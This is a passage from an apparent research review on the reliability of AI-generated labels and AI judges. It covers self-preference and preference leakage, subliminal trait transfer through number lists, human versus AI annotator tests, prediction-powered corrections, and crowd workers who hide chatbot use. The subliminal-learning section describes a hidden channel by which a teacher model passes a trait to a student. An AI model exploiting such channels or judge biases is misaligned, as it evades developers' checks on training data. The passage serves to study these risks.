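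Even the 86% may not reflect self-preference. A model that gets a question wrong is likely to judge other answers to it badly, and might choose any answer with the same mistake. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the judge's own inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. Only the difference between the two results counts as self-preference.

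For example, on a test of general helpfulness, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave its own inferior answers a 37.6% chance of being better. The chance it gave other models' inferior answers differed by only 4.9 points. Across reproductions of four earlier studies, using this comparison as a control removed an average of 89.6% of the measured effect, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. Some judges still showed a clear bias, including a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model with a difference of 22.9 points. With the control in place, Roytburg and colleagues also found only limited evidence that reasoning before the verdict helps.

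Early studies therefore overstated self-preference, probably by a wide margin. But the control may also remove a preference that matters for training. If a judge favours a style that several models share, it will favour their answers as much as its own. The difference will then be zero, but a chatbot trained on the judge's verdicts would still learn that style.

### What the judge knows about the author

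Naming an author can shift an LLM judge's scores even when the author has no effect on the work. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the test by having ten models each choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200. Each model did this 30 times, then scored all the selections on a seven-point scale.

When the judges did not know who had made a selection, seven of the ten scored their own selections higher on average. Much of this difference reflected the quality of the selections. For example, Kimi K2.6 rated its own more than a point above the others, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. No self-preference remained after the researchers adjusted for quality and each judge's strictness and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same score.

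They then described selections to the judges either as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model", sometimes truthfully and sometimes not. Selections described as the judge's own scored 0.43 points higher on average than those described as another model's, and who had really made the selection had no significant effect. Six judges both raised the scores of work described as their own and lowered the scores of work described as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 did only the first, and GPT-5.5 only the second. In a smaller test with research proposals, the same descriptions shifted overall scores by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, but judges rated proposals described as their own slightly less feasible.

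The results of the blind test support leaving the author's identity out of the prompt as a precaution. This is harder when a developer asks a model to criticise and revise its own answer, because the model can tell from the request that it wrote the answer.

### When the judge is related to the teacher

A chatbot trained on one model's answers can inherit a style that a related model rewards when judging it. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers, then had the three original models judge these students against one another on two standard sets of questions.

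The leakage score compares two judges' verdicts on the same pair of students. Suppose GPT-4o picks its own student over Gemini's 62% of the time, while Gemini picks GPT-4o's student 38% of the time. The average is 50%, and 62% is 24% higher in relative terms. If Gemini picks its own student equally often, the leakage score is 24%.

With Mistral-7B as the student model, the score was 23.6% for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and about zero for GPT-4o and Llama. A larger student, Qwen-2.5-14B, showed a similar pattern. The score detects only disagreement between the two judges and would miss a bias they share, so the zero does not prove that GPT-4o and Llama were fair judges.

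Li and colleagues then used the Mistral models trained on data from GPT-4o and Gemini to vary how the judge was related to the model that supplied the data.

| Source of the student's training and its relation to the judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Answers written by the judge | 23.6% |
| Answers written by an earlier student of the judge | 19.3–22.3% |
| Answers written by a close relative of the judge, such as GPT-4o for GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
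| Answers written by a more distant relative, such as GPT-4o for GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |
| Preference labels supplied by the judge | 5.2% |
| Four of the judge's answers shown in the prompt, with no training | −2.7% |

The difference between the first and fifth rows matters for anyone choosing how to use an AI labeller. A student that imitates a model's answers learns their phrasing and layout token by token, whereas a preference label only indicates which of two existing answers is better. The score also rose steadily with the share of AI-written answers in the training data, and it did not disappear below any threshold.

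This finding casts further doubt on tests in which GPT-4 grades chatbots trained on GPT-4's answers. Evidence from public rankings is weak. Three Vicuna models, which learned from a GPT model's answers, ranked on average 1.33 places higher in a ranking judged by GPT-4 than in one based on human votes. With only three related models, a difference this small could easily have other causes.

Judges recognised their own students' answers at roughly chance level, so this bias does not seem to depend on recognition. However, a small text classifier correctly identified which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time, which means the teachers had left consistent traces. In a later version of the test, the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers to neutralise their style.

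Paraphrasing worked less well when Li and colleagues compared GPT-4's verdicts with human ones. They measured how much more often GPT-4 erred in favour of a related student model than against it. The difference was 17.8 points at first, 18.7 after paraphrasing, and 18.3 when the prompt warned against bias. Adjusting GPT-4's scores using a separate set of examples reduced the difference to 7.3 points.

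The simplest safeguard is to use an unrelated judge. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends reserving one model, or one family of models, for evaluation and not using it in anything under test, but warns that some bias may survive because different companies train on much of the same text. The low score for distantly related models in the table suggests that a more distant judge helps, but only people or a checker can reveal a preference that all the available models share.

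### Biases that survive the instructions

Written principles do not necessarily override a labelling model's biases. The reward for sycophancy that Gaebler and colleagues found and corrected came from only one of their three models, Gemma. The weights based on Qwen's rankings were almost neutral, and the weights based on GPT-OSS's rankings penalised sycophancy. All three models were given the same constitution, which discourages sycophancy, so the difference probably came from the models themselves.

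Besides penalising sycophancy itself, the researchers tried a general constraint on the rubric's weights, so that desirable behaviours could never lower an answer's score and undesirable ones could never raise it. The labels then determined only how much each behaviour mattered. The results were broadly similar.

Gaebler and colleagues also traced a known bias from the labels to the trained model. The task was to recommend one of two jobs, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men, to a person whose name and pronouns indicated a gender. They reversed a growing share of the preference labels to favour the stereotypical job, trained reward models on those labels, and used the reward models to train chatbots.

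With ordinary reward models, the chatbots' recommendations became more stereotyped as the labels did. The bias also spread to film recommendations, which were not part of the training. With the rubric-based reward, the recommendations hardly changed. The rubric could penalise treating men and women differently, but no item recorded which group benefited, so the reward could hardly favour the stereotype. The same limitation can be a weakness when the rubric omits a behaviour the developer cares about.

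### Traits carried by lists of numbers

The biases described so far leave traces in the data that a person could in principle notice. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) reported that a model can also pick up a preference from data that appear unrelated to it. They told a teacher model to love a particular animal, then had it continue lists of numbers. After they filtered the lists and trained a student model on them, the student began to name that animal as its favourite. The effect depended on the teacher and student coming from the same base model.

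Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment in a way that shows when it works. Their teacher was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model instructed to love an animal, and they kept only the continuations made up entirely of three-digit numbers and separators. The student was the same model without that instruction, trained on 10,000 of these lists. They then asked the student 50 differently worded questions about the trait, 100 times each.

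Before training, the model's answers mentioned wolves 8.9% of the time. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, they mentioned wolves up to 50.4% of the time. Strong effects also appeared for cats, eagles and owls, but not for dolphins. Gemma 3 also picked up traits this way, but Llama 3.1 did not.

The effect probably depends on a shared base model because the same internal change alters both the teacher's animal preference and, very slightly, its choice of numbers. A student with the same starting weights can reproduce those numbers by making the same change. In a different model, the numbers and the animal would not be linked this way. Nief and colleagues cite an experiment by Schrodi and colleagues in which the effect vanished when training skipped the few tokens on which the teacher and the student would have made different predictions.

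However, the effect was sensitive to how the student was trained. The researchers used LoRA, a method that saves compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of added ones. A setting called rank determines how many weights are added. The student's wolf preference was 1.0% at rank 2, peaked at 50.4% at rank 32, and fell to 22.0% at rank 256. When the researchers trained all the model's weights instead, the transfer disappeared.

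How often a student mentioned wolves also depended on the system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the conversation. The 50.4% came from a student trained and tested with Qwen's usual system prompt. When that prompt was left out of the test, the same student mentioned wolves 12.9% of the time. A student trained with a prompt that identified it as ChatGPT mentioned wolves 97.9% of the time under that prompt and 0.9% under Qwen's.

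Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is unstable and depends on LoRA settings and context. Their evidence is convincing for the small open models they tested, but it does not explain the strongest original results, the consistent effects that Cloud and colleagues found in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Cloud and colleagues used OpenAI's training service, and OpenAI does not disclose how it trains models there. LoRA is also common in commercial training services, and a matching prompt is not unusual, because a developer may well train and run a chatbot with the same one. For owls and wolves, the effect occurred even with an empty system prompt, apparently through the hidden markers that separate the turns of a chat.

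Developers cannot rule out an inherited trait by inspecting AI-written data. Choosing a teacher with a different base model removes the known route of inheritance, and training all the weights also removed it in these tests. The risk is greatest when a model writes training answers for another version built on the same base. It is less clear whether preference labels could carry a trait in the same way, since a choice between two answers reveals far less about the labelling model than thousands of tokens it wrote.

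## Comparisons of human and AI labels on the same items

*ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) compared ChatGPT with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. In the published version, both followed the same written instructions to label 6,183 tweets and news articles by relevance, topic, stance or framing. ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate on average, and its labels cost less than a third of a cent each, about a thirtieth of the workers' price.

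Turkopticon, an organisation of Mechanical Turk workers, replied to the first draft in *Beware the Hype*. It objected that the study covered only tweets and had not been peer reviewed. Both objections were fair at the time, but Gilardi and colleagues later added the news articles and published the study in a peer-reviewed journal. Turkopticon also complained that clients blame workers for bad results without looking at their own task design.

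The study's methods give some support to that complaint. Gilardi and colleagues screened their workers, hiring only people in the United States with Amazon's "Masters" qualification and an approval rate above 90%. Yet two workers gave a text the same label only 56% of the time, compared with 79% for political science students trained by the researchers. The written instructions may not have been enough without training, or some workers may have rushed (or used a chatbot, which would contaminate the human baseline).

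Accuracy in this study meant agreement with the students on texts where two students had agreed with each other. This excluded roughly a fifth of the labels, presumably the most debatable ones. The result therefore shows that ChatGPT applied the researchers' categories better than the crowd did in the clearer cases. Even in those cases, its accuracy varied. In deciding whether a tweet was about content moderation, a choice between two options, it agreed with the students on 70% of older tweets and 59% of tweets from 2023.

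Preference labels are harder to score because people often disagree about which answer is better. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, tested 50 open-weight judges on eight sets of human preferences. The judges matched the human choice 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Averaging over both orders of the answers raised the match rate to 63%. On MT-Bench, one of the eight sets, the judges reached 70% with this averaging, although people agreed with one another only 65% of the time.

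An AI judge that picks the majority answer can agree with people more often than they agree with one another. If 75% of people prefer answer A in every pair, two random people agree 62.5% of the time, while a judge that always picks A agrees with a random person 75% of the time. A raw agreement score therefore means little without a measurement of how often people agree with one another on the same items.

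### Tests for replacing a person with a model

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) compares a model with individual people instead of with a perfect score. The model and at least three people label the same 50 to 100 items. The researcher sets one person aside and checks, item by item, whether that person's label or the model's is closer to the other people's labels. A tie counts in favour of both. The researcher repeats this for each person, and the model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

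A model can win the comparison without being better than the person, because the test subtracts an allowance from the person's score to reflect the higher cost of human labour. The allowance is 10 percentage points for crowd workers, 15 for skilled annotators and 20 for experts. Suppose the model does at least as well as a crowd worker on 80% of the items, and the worker does at least as well as the model on 85%. The allowance reduces the worker's score to 75%, so the model wins if there are enough items to rule out chance. Because the allowance is larger for experts, a model can fall further behind them than behind crowd workers and still pass. This reflects what experts cost, but a maker of medical software might want the opposite.

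Calderon and colleagues tried six models, including GPT-4o, on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. The exception was MT-Bench, where experts compare two chatbot conversations. It is the dataset closest to preference labelling. Results also differed within datasets. On photographs of skin lesions, every model tested passed on questions about colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. When the models rated the emotional support that chatbots gave to queer teenagers, they all passed on sensitivity but failed on four of the other nine aspects.

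This test needs the same people to label every item, which crowd workers rarely do. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and measures how far agreement falls on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. By default, disagreement may grow by at most a tenth. If people score 0.6, their disagreement is 0.4, so agreement with the model's label included has to stay above 0.56.

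The researchers applied the test to 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 35% of 201 pairings, or 47% when each could use the best of up to five kinds of prompt. The second figure is slightly inflated because every extra prompt gives a model another chance to pass. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt. No model passed on a dataset about loneliness, where the agreement score was 0.90 for people and 0.61 for the best mixed panel.

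One image dataset had known correct answers, so Omar and colleagues could check the test itself. People labeled 94% of those images correctly. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least that accurate, eight passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test works where a correct answer exists, but the test can't detect a mistake that the model and the people share.

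A pass is weaker evidence for much of the preference data used to train chatbots. In most of the datasets where people compared AI-generated outputs, human agreement was below 0.2. In simulations, a model that labelled at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, because the test permits a larger loss when people disagree more. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2.

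### What a matching average hides

Calderon and colleagues prove that, when the labels are categories, a model that always gives the majority's label gets the highest possible score in their comparison, even though it never expresses a minority view.

Suppose ten people rate each of 100 posts and split 6 to 4 in favour of "offensive" every time. A model rates each post ten times and never changes its answer, calling 60 posts offensive and 40 inoffensive. The average is 60% in both datasets. Entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, shows the difference. For each post, the human labels have an entropy of

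−0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4 ≈ 0.97 bits

This is close to the maximum of 1 bit, which an even split would give. The model's ten identical labels have an entropy of zero. Another model trained on them could not learn that the choice was close.

Researchers sometimes mistake this loss of variation for success. In *Are Large Language Models the Future Crowd Workers of Linguistics?*, Ferrazzo (2025) repeated an experiment in which Spanish–English bilinguals chose a Spanish article for an English noun, such as "border". When the Spanish translation was recognisably feminine (*frontera*), the speakers chose the feminine article 55% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini chose it 88% of the time. The original study asked how bilinguals actually assign gender, so the speakers' divided answers were its result, but Ferrazzo writes that the model outperformed them.

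Pooling all raters can hide a model's failure within a particular social group. Omar and colleagues examined a dataset in which people from 13 overlapping groups, defined by age, education, gender and race, rated the safety of chatbot conversations. Four models passed the test when the researchers pooled all the raters, but only Gemma-3-12B passed within every group. Gemini 3.1 Pro and two GPT-5.6 models failed among Latinx raters. A failure does not prove that a model misjudges what a group thinks, since the data may have been too uncertain to show otherwise.

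One possible remedy is to ask the model to answer as a member of a particular group. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, tested this with 3,200 people in the United States, 16 identities and four models from 2023. For each question, they compared 100 answers from people with a given identity with 100 answers from a model told to adopt it.

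The models' answers were less varied than the people's on nearly every measure. When the researchers sorted the answers onto five-point scales, GPT-4's hundred answers tended to cover only three points. When asked what it is like to be non-binary, the models often wrote about people ignoring their pronouns, as if everyone in the group used the same ones, while some human participants explained that not everyone does. Raising the randomness of GPT-4's output did not solve the problem, because the text became incoherent before it was as varied in meaning as the human answers.

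For several groups, including non-binary people and people with impaired vision, the models' answers also resembled outsiders' imitations more than members' own accounts. In one answer about immigration, given as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 focused on not being able to see images of crowds at the border.

Wang and colleagues attribute both faults to training on web text, which rarely records who wrote it, and to a training objective that favours the most likely answer. They therefore expect newer models trained the same way to have the same faults. Their evidence is weaker for labelling. When asked whether a message was toxic, the models showed no tendency to sound like outsiders, because identity made little difference to the answers of either people or models. The models' answers were still less varied than people's.

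### Too much "Other" and "Neutral"

Labelling models can also overuse catch-all and neutral categories. In *MultiSoc-4D*, Pramanik, Antu and colleagues (2026) divided more than 58,000 Bengali social media comments among ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Each model labelled its share for topic, sentiment, hate and sarcasm. Overall, the models labelled the topic of 51.8% of the comments as "Other" and the sentiment of 65.3% as "Neutral".

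Those shares alone are not evidence of a fault, because people who labelled a reference set of 500 comments under the same instructions chose "Other" for 58% and "Neutral" for 63%. The better comparison uses only those 500 comments, which all the labellers saw.

| Comments out of 500 | People | Claude | ChatGPT | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic "Other" | 291 | 169 | 427 | 390 | 441 |
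| Sentiment "Neutral" | 316 | 173 | 446 | 460 | 470 |
| Hateful | 46 | 26 | 9 | 11 | 10 |
| Sarcastic | 35 | 33 | 12 | 2 | 7 |

On average, the models used "Other" for 71% of these comments and "Neutral" for 77%. Pramanik and colleagues describe this as a tendency of all four models, but Claude used both categories much less than people did. All four models found less hate than people did.

Pramanik and colleagues blame an instruction to choose "Other", "Neutral" or "No" when unsure. People had the same instruction but used it less than three of the models did, so it cannot be the whole explanation. Testing without the instruction would show how much it contributes, but the researchers leave alternatives, such as an "Uncertain" label, to later work. The reference set also has only one human label per comment and dimension, so it cannot show how many of the 46 hateful comments other people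 would also have called hateful.

Pramanik and colleagues found that the models agreed about sarcasm no more often than chance would predict. Their raw agreement was high because they nearly always answered "No", and two labellers who each answer "No" at random 97% of the time will agree on 94% of items. A developer who checks AI labels by comparing several models could easily mistake this sort of agreement for accuracy.

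The error carried over to other models that Pramanik and colleagues trained on the chatbots' labels. They tested some of the best ones against the human reference set using macro-F1, which gives the rare label as much weight as the common one. The models scored 0.48 or 0.49 for hateful comments, and a program that always answered "No" would score about 0.48. A systematic bias had nearly removed the rare label from a dataset of 58,000 comments, whereas in the mathematical models chance removed rare labels from small samples.

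### Is the disagreement worth keeping?

Some disagreement among human raters is not useful. Calderon and colleagues list untrained workers, people unsuited to the task and unclear guidelines among its causes, along with subjects on which opinions truly differ. Tired people also make mistakes. If four out of ten raters label a picture of a cat "dog", a model that labels it "cat" all ten times removes an error, along with 0.97 bits of entropy that had no value.

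One way to separate error from opinion is to ask the same people again. Suppose four out of ten people label an item "inoffensive". If everyone had a 40% chance of giving that answer each time, we would expect only one or two of the four to repeat it. If the four hold a settled view, nearly all of them will. Another way is to improve training and instructions, which should reduce mistakes more than differences of opinion. In the study by Gilardi and colleagues, trained students agreed with each other far more often than crowd workers who had the same written guidelines, so much of the crowd workers' disagreement was probably avoidable.

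A third method is to compare groups. If people agree more with members of their own group than with everyone else, random error cannot explain the difference. The failures among Latinx raters are a hint of such a difference, but measuring agreement within and between groups would test for it more directly.

Omar and colleagues found that replacing a person with a model increased agreement in 49 of the 71 pairings where the model passed their replacement test with the standard prompt. This is an improvement if the person was making mistakes, but a loss if they held a different view. A stricter version of the test fails models that raise agreement too much, whether they do so by correcting errors or by suppressing opinions.

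### Wrong conclusions from accurate labels

Researchers also use labels as data, and a small bias in the labels can distort their results even when overall accuracy is high. Suppose a researcher compares 5,000 speeches from each of two parties, and 20% of each party's speeches mention taxes. A model finds 95% of these mentions in one party's speeches but only 80% in the other's, perhaps because the second party uses less familiar phrases, and it produces no false positives. The model labels 97.5% of the speeches correctly, but the measured rates are 19% and 16%, a difference nearly four times its standard error. The researcher would wrongly conclude that the parties differ, and a larger sample would make the false difference look more certain.

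In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often labels from models lead to wrong conclusions. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies with 18 models and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one that the human labels supported. Models with at least 70 billion parameters led to wrong conclusions about 31% of the time, and the smallest models about half the time.

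Missed effects were more common than false ones. The risk of error ranged from 5% for detecting humour to more than 65% for classifying ideology with some models and prompts. It approached 70% for results near the usual threshold for statistical significance. Such results would often change with a different set of human labels too, so not all of the 31% is due to the AI labels. Errors were no less likely on tasks where human experts agreed well.

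Baumann and colleagues found that a dishonest researcher could choose among the models and a handful of prompt rewordings to produce a significant result for 94.4% of the hypotheses where no effect existed, and to reverse the direction of 68.3% of the real effects. Readers could not detect this selection from the finished study.

### Correcting AI labels with a human sample

A researcher who has some human labels can correct the total without giving up the AI labels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general method that works whatever model supplied the labels. Its simplest form, which *PERRY* (2025) sets out, estimates an average as

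AI average on the large set + average of (human label − AI label) on the human sample

Suppose a model marks 12% of 50,000 items as positive. People label another 500 items, drawn at random from the same source, and mark 15% of them positive, while the model marks 11% of those 500. The model's rate is 4 points too low on the sample, so the corrected estimate is 12% + 4% = 16%. This is higher than the 15% from people's labels alone because, by chance, the model marked a slightly smaller share of the 500 items positive than of the 50,000.

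With N items in the large set and n in the human sample, the variance of the estimate is

Var(AI label)/N + Var(human label − AI label)/n

The first term is almost zero when N is 50,000, so the second one determines the precision. If the model misses 5% of the 500 items and wrongly marks 1%, the standard error is about 1.1 points, compared with 1.6 points for the human labels alone. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) expresses such gains as an effective sample size, the number of human labels that would give the same precision without the model. Here it is about 1,070, roughly double the 500 human labels actually used.

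The gain disappears when the difference between human and AI labels varies as much as the human labels do. If the model missed 9% of the items and wrongly marked 5%, its overall rate would still be 11% and the estimate would still be 16%. But the standard error would be nearly 1.7 points, and the human labels alone would have given a more precise estimate.

*PPI++* (2023) avoids this outcome by multiplying every AI label by a weight λ. When λ is 1, the formula is the one above, and when λ is 0, only the human labels count. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the model is biased, and that a suitable λ makes it at least as precise as the human labels alone. With the best λ and a very large N, the variance becomes

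(1 − R²) × Var(human label)/n

where R is the correlation between human and AI labels. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) turns this into a rule of thumb: the number of human labels needed falls by about R². In the example with 5% missed and 1% wrongly marked, R² is about 0.56, so the researcher needs 56% fewer human labels. With a correlation of 0.2 the saving is only 4%.

AI preference labels often help little. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) applied *PPI++* to 5,360 comparisons where the model's preferences were only weakly related to people's, and the improvement was marginal. Keeping only the comparisons on which the model and people were likely to agree helped more. According to *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026), keeping a model's probabilities for all the categories, instead of just its top choice, can also change how precise the corrected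 result is.

Design-based supervised learning uses the same idea when some items are more likely than others to be labeled by a person. If people label 1% of ordinary posts and 10% of suspicious ones, each correction counts 100 times for an ordinary post and 10 times for a suspicious one, so the corrections still represent the whole collection. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023), which introduced the method, reports little bias and roughly correct margins of error across 18 classification tasks. It also warns that the method depends on accurate human labels. If the people labeling the sample are wrong, or have secretly used the same model, the correction will reproduce their errors.

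Baumann and colleagues tested corrections of this kind and found that they brought false positives down to the intended rate but raised the share of real effects that researchers missed by up to 60 percentage points. This follows from the variance formula. With an R² of 0.56, the corrected estimate from a study with 100,000 AI labels and 100 human labels is only about as precise as an estimate from 230 human labels. Using 100 human labels alone kept false positives to around 10%, compared with 30–40% for uncorrected mixtures of human and AI labels.

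The corrected total in the example implies that the model missed about 2,000 more positive items than it wrongly marked as positive, but it doesn't show which items are mislabeled. A student model trained on the 50,000 labels would therefore still learn from uncorrected labels.

Human labels can sometimes help repair individual AI labels as well. Mukherjee and Sitaram used them to train a small classifier, called a probe, on a judge's internal activations instead of its verdicts. On a benchmark designed so that the better-looking answer is the worse one, the judges' verdicts matched human labels only 46% of the time, while the probes matched them 85% of the time. Much of the probes' accuracy came from superficial clues, since always choosing the shorter answer would have scored 80%. With the influence of length, position and similar features removed, the probes still reached 69%. The judges'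 activations therefore contained useful information that was missing from their verdicts. On two of the eight benchmarks, the probes did no better, or slightly worse, than averaging the judges' verdicts over both orders of the answers.

### Choosing comparisons for a biased judge

A developer can also limit the effect of an AI judge's bias by choosing which answers to compare. If the better answer in every pair is also the longer one, the developer cannot tell from the judge's choices whether it rewards quality or length. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for selecting more informative pairs. The judge labels the selected pairs, whereas in Ding and colleagues' scheme people label the selected items. A separate sample of human labels helps to distinguish the judge's bias from what people want.

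The method uses the Bradley-Terry formula for people's choices. For the judge's choices, it adds to the score gap a bias that might depend on the difference in length. In the simplest case, with one measure of quality, one source of bias and no human sample, the useful information in the judge's labels is

information if the judge were unbiased × (1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between the quality difference and the length difference across the chosen pairs. If r is 0.9, a thousand comparisons are worth only 190. If the developer picks pairs in which the longer answer is often the worse one, so that r falls to 0.3, the same number are worth 910. The full method handles many features at once and gives priority to errors that would change which answers the chatbot favours.

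Correcting the judge beforehand would not be enough, because biases that cancel out over an ordinary mixture of pairs may not cancel out when a method picks only the pairs that look most informative. Du and colleagues tested their selection method with 17 judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots' answers. Their method's loss, a proxy for how far the resulting chatbot would fall short of what people want, was 29.1% lower than that of an otherwise identical method that ignored the overlap between quality and bias. Their method also predicted new human choices better.

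The method has to estimate the judge's bias from earlier comparisons that both people and the judge have labelled. Du and colleagues show that if this estimate is poor, the set of comparisons the method chooses can be no better than one chosen without adjusting for bias, or even worse.

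## Field studies of crowd workers who hand their tasks to AI

Corrections for biased AI labels depend on a sample of labels that people made themselves, but crowd workers can earn more by having a chatbot do the labeling. If a task pays $1 and takes four minutes, a worker earns $15 an hour. Pasting in a chatbot's answer after one minute raises that to $60.

Around June 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) had 44 workers on Mechanical Turk condense medical research abstracts to about 100 words, which produced 46 distinct summaries. The task came from an earlier study of how information gets lost when people summarise, so even a good chatbot summary would have been useless for that purpose.

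To estimate how many workers had used ChatGPT, the researchers trained a classifier on summaries that people had written before ChatGPT existed and on 320 that ChatGPT wrote for the same abstracts. It correctly classified 99% of test summaries of known origin. It then gave each new summary a probability of being AI-written. Counting every summary above 50% gave 21 of the 46, or 46%, and counting only those above 98% gave 15, or 33%. The often-quoted range of 33–46% comes from these two cut-offs and does not include sampling error. With so few summaries, the 95% confidence intervals run from 20% to 45% for the strict cut-off and from 31% to 61% for the loose one.

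The task page also recorded keystrokes and pasting, which gave the researchers an independent check on the classifier. Workers typed five of the summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labeled all five human-written. Of the summaries with pasted text, 13 shared little wording with the abstract, and the classifier labeled 10 of those AI-written even at the strict cut-off. Pasting alone would have been a poor signal of AI use, because workers pasted text in 41 of the 46 summaries and often took sentences from the abstract itself.

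### Asking workers not to use AI

For *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) gave the same task in July 2023 to workers on Prolific, a platform designed for academic research. Two members of the team worked for Prolific. When the instructions did not mention AI, 33–35% of the summaries appeared to be AI-written, depending on how the share was calculated.

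The researchers then divided 720 workers among nine conditions. They asked some workers directly not to use AI and warned that they would be monitoring. They asked others indirectly, by telling them to use their own words, and made no request of the rest. The abstract appeared as ordinary text, as an image, or on a page that blocked copying and pasting. The table shows four of the conditions. "Traces" means that a worker finished impossibly fast or pasted in the blank lines that ChatGPT's website added to copied text.

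| Measure against AI use | Classifier's estimate | Workers who admitted using AI | Traces of AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 15.8% | 10.9% |
| Direct request | 24.0% | 3.0% | 7.1% |
| Pasting blocked | 24.1% | 4.9% | 1.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 9.1% | 0.0% |

Together, the direct request and the block on pasting cut the classifier's estimate of AI use by 43%. Showing the text as an image worked about as well as blocking pasting, while the indirect request made no clear difference. The direct request alone lowered admissions of AI use by about four-fifths but the classifier's estimate by only about an eighth, so it may have led some workers to hide their use. But each condition had only about 80 workers, and the estimates are uncertain by several percentage points.

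Blocking pasting also removes one of the two traces, so some workers may have used AI despite the zero in the last row. The 15.8% may be too high. In the first Prolific study, the classifier labelled 9% of summaries as AI-written even when the worker had not copied and pasted anything, and some of those labels were probably mistakes.

Workers' own reports were also unreliable. The researchers promised that admitting AI use would not affect anyone's pay or account, but only 11 of the 31 workers with traces of AI use admitted it.

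The summaries that the classifier called AI-written kept 40% of the key terms about a study's participants, treatment and results, compared with 31% for the human ones. They were also much more alike, scoring 45.6% on a measure of shared wording between summaries of the same abstract, compared with 27.1% for human summaries. The 2025 version of *Prevalence and Prevention* reports that the direct request also reduced the retention of key terms by 5.8%. The researchers suspect that workers who had read the request avoided reusing phrases from the abstract. A ban could therefore make the data worse for a developer who only wants informative summaries, but it helps one who wants to preserve the variety of human writing.

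Prolific says reminders within the question cut AI use by 61% in its internal tests. The company sells a tool for detecting AI answers and does not explain in its announcement how it measured the reduction.

### One survey on two platforms

*A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) used a survey about privacy and drones, with both written and multiple-choice questions. This is closer to ordinary research than summarising an abstract, which is an unusually tempting task to hand to a chatbot. Xu and Malkin recruited 250 people in the United States in July and August 2025, all with approval rates above 98% on their platform.

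The researchers flagged people who both copied at least ten words of the survey and pasted at least ten words from elsewhere, and people who pasted at least once for every written question. They also looked for chatbot remnants in the pasted text, such as the words "Ask ChatGPT", and flagged anyone who admitted using AI.

| Platform and version of the survey | Participants | Suspected of using AI |
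|---|---|---|
| Prolific, 5 minutes | 50 | 8% |
| Prolific, 10 minutes | 50 | 2% |
| Prolific, 5 minutes, with a request not to use AI | 50 | 0% |
| Mechanical Turk, 5 minutes | 49 | 83.7% |
| Mechanical Turk, 5 minutes, with pasting blocked | 51 | At least 27.5%, judged by other signs |

The difference between the platforms is far too large to be due to chance. But in the basic survey, 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had internet addresses closely related to another participant's, while no Prolific participants did. One person or group may have run several accounts, so the 41 flagged responses do not necessarily come from 41 people. The high approval rates did not prevent these problems.

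The differences among the Prolific groups are much weaker evidence. The 8% is four people, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 19%. If the request not to use AI had no effect, all four would still be in the same group about 12% of the time. The longer survey had one suspected user instead of four, which does not support the idea that people turn to AI when a survey gets longer, although ten minutes is still short.

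Blocking pasting on Mechanical Turk appeared to reduce AI use but did not produce good data. About 29% of the responses were useless, such as "yes" or "no" to a question that asked for an explanation. Another 14% had no keystroke records, probably because participants had disabled the survey's tracking code, which would have let them paste freely. Xu and Malkin's usual signals of AI use depended on pasting, so the 27.5% rate with pasting blocked is not directly comparable with the 83.7% rate without blocking.

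They also tested several other signals against their own flags. Suspected AI users switched browser tabs more often, and a rule based on frequent switching matched the flags 79.9% of the time. A rule that never suspected anyone would have matched them 77% of the time, so tab-switching alone adds little.

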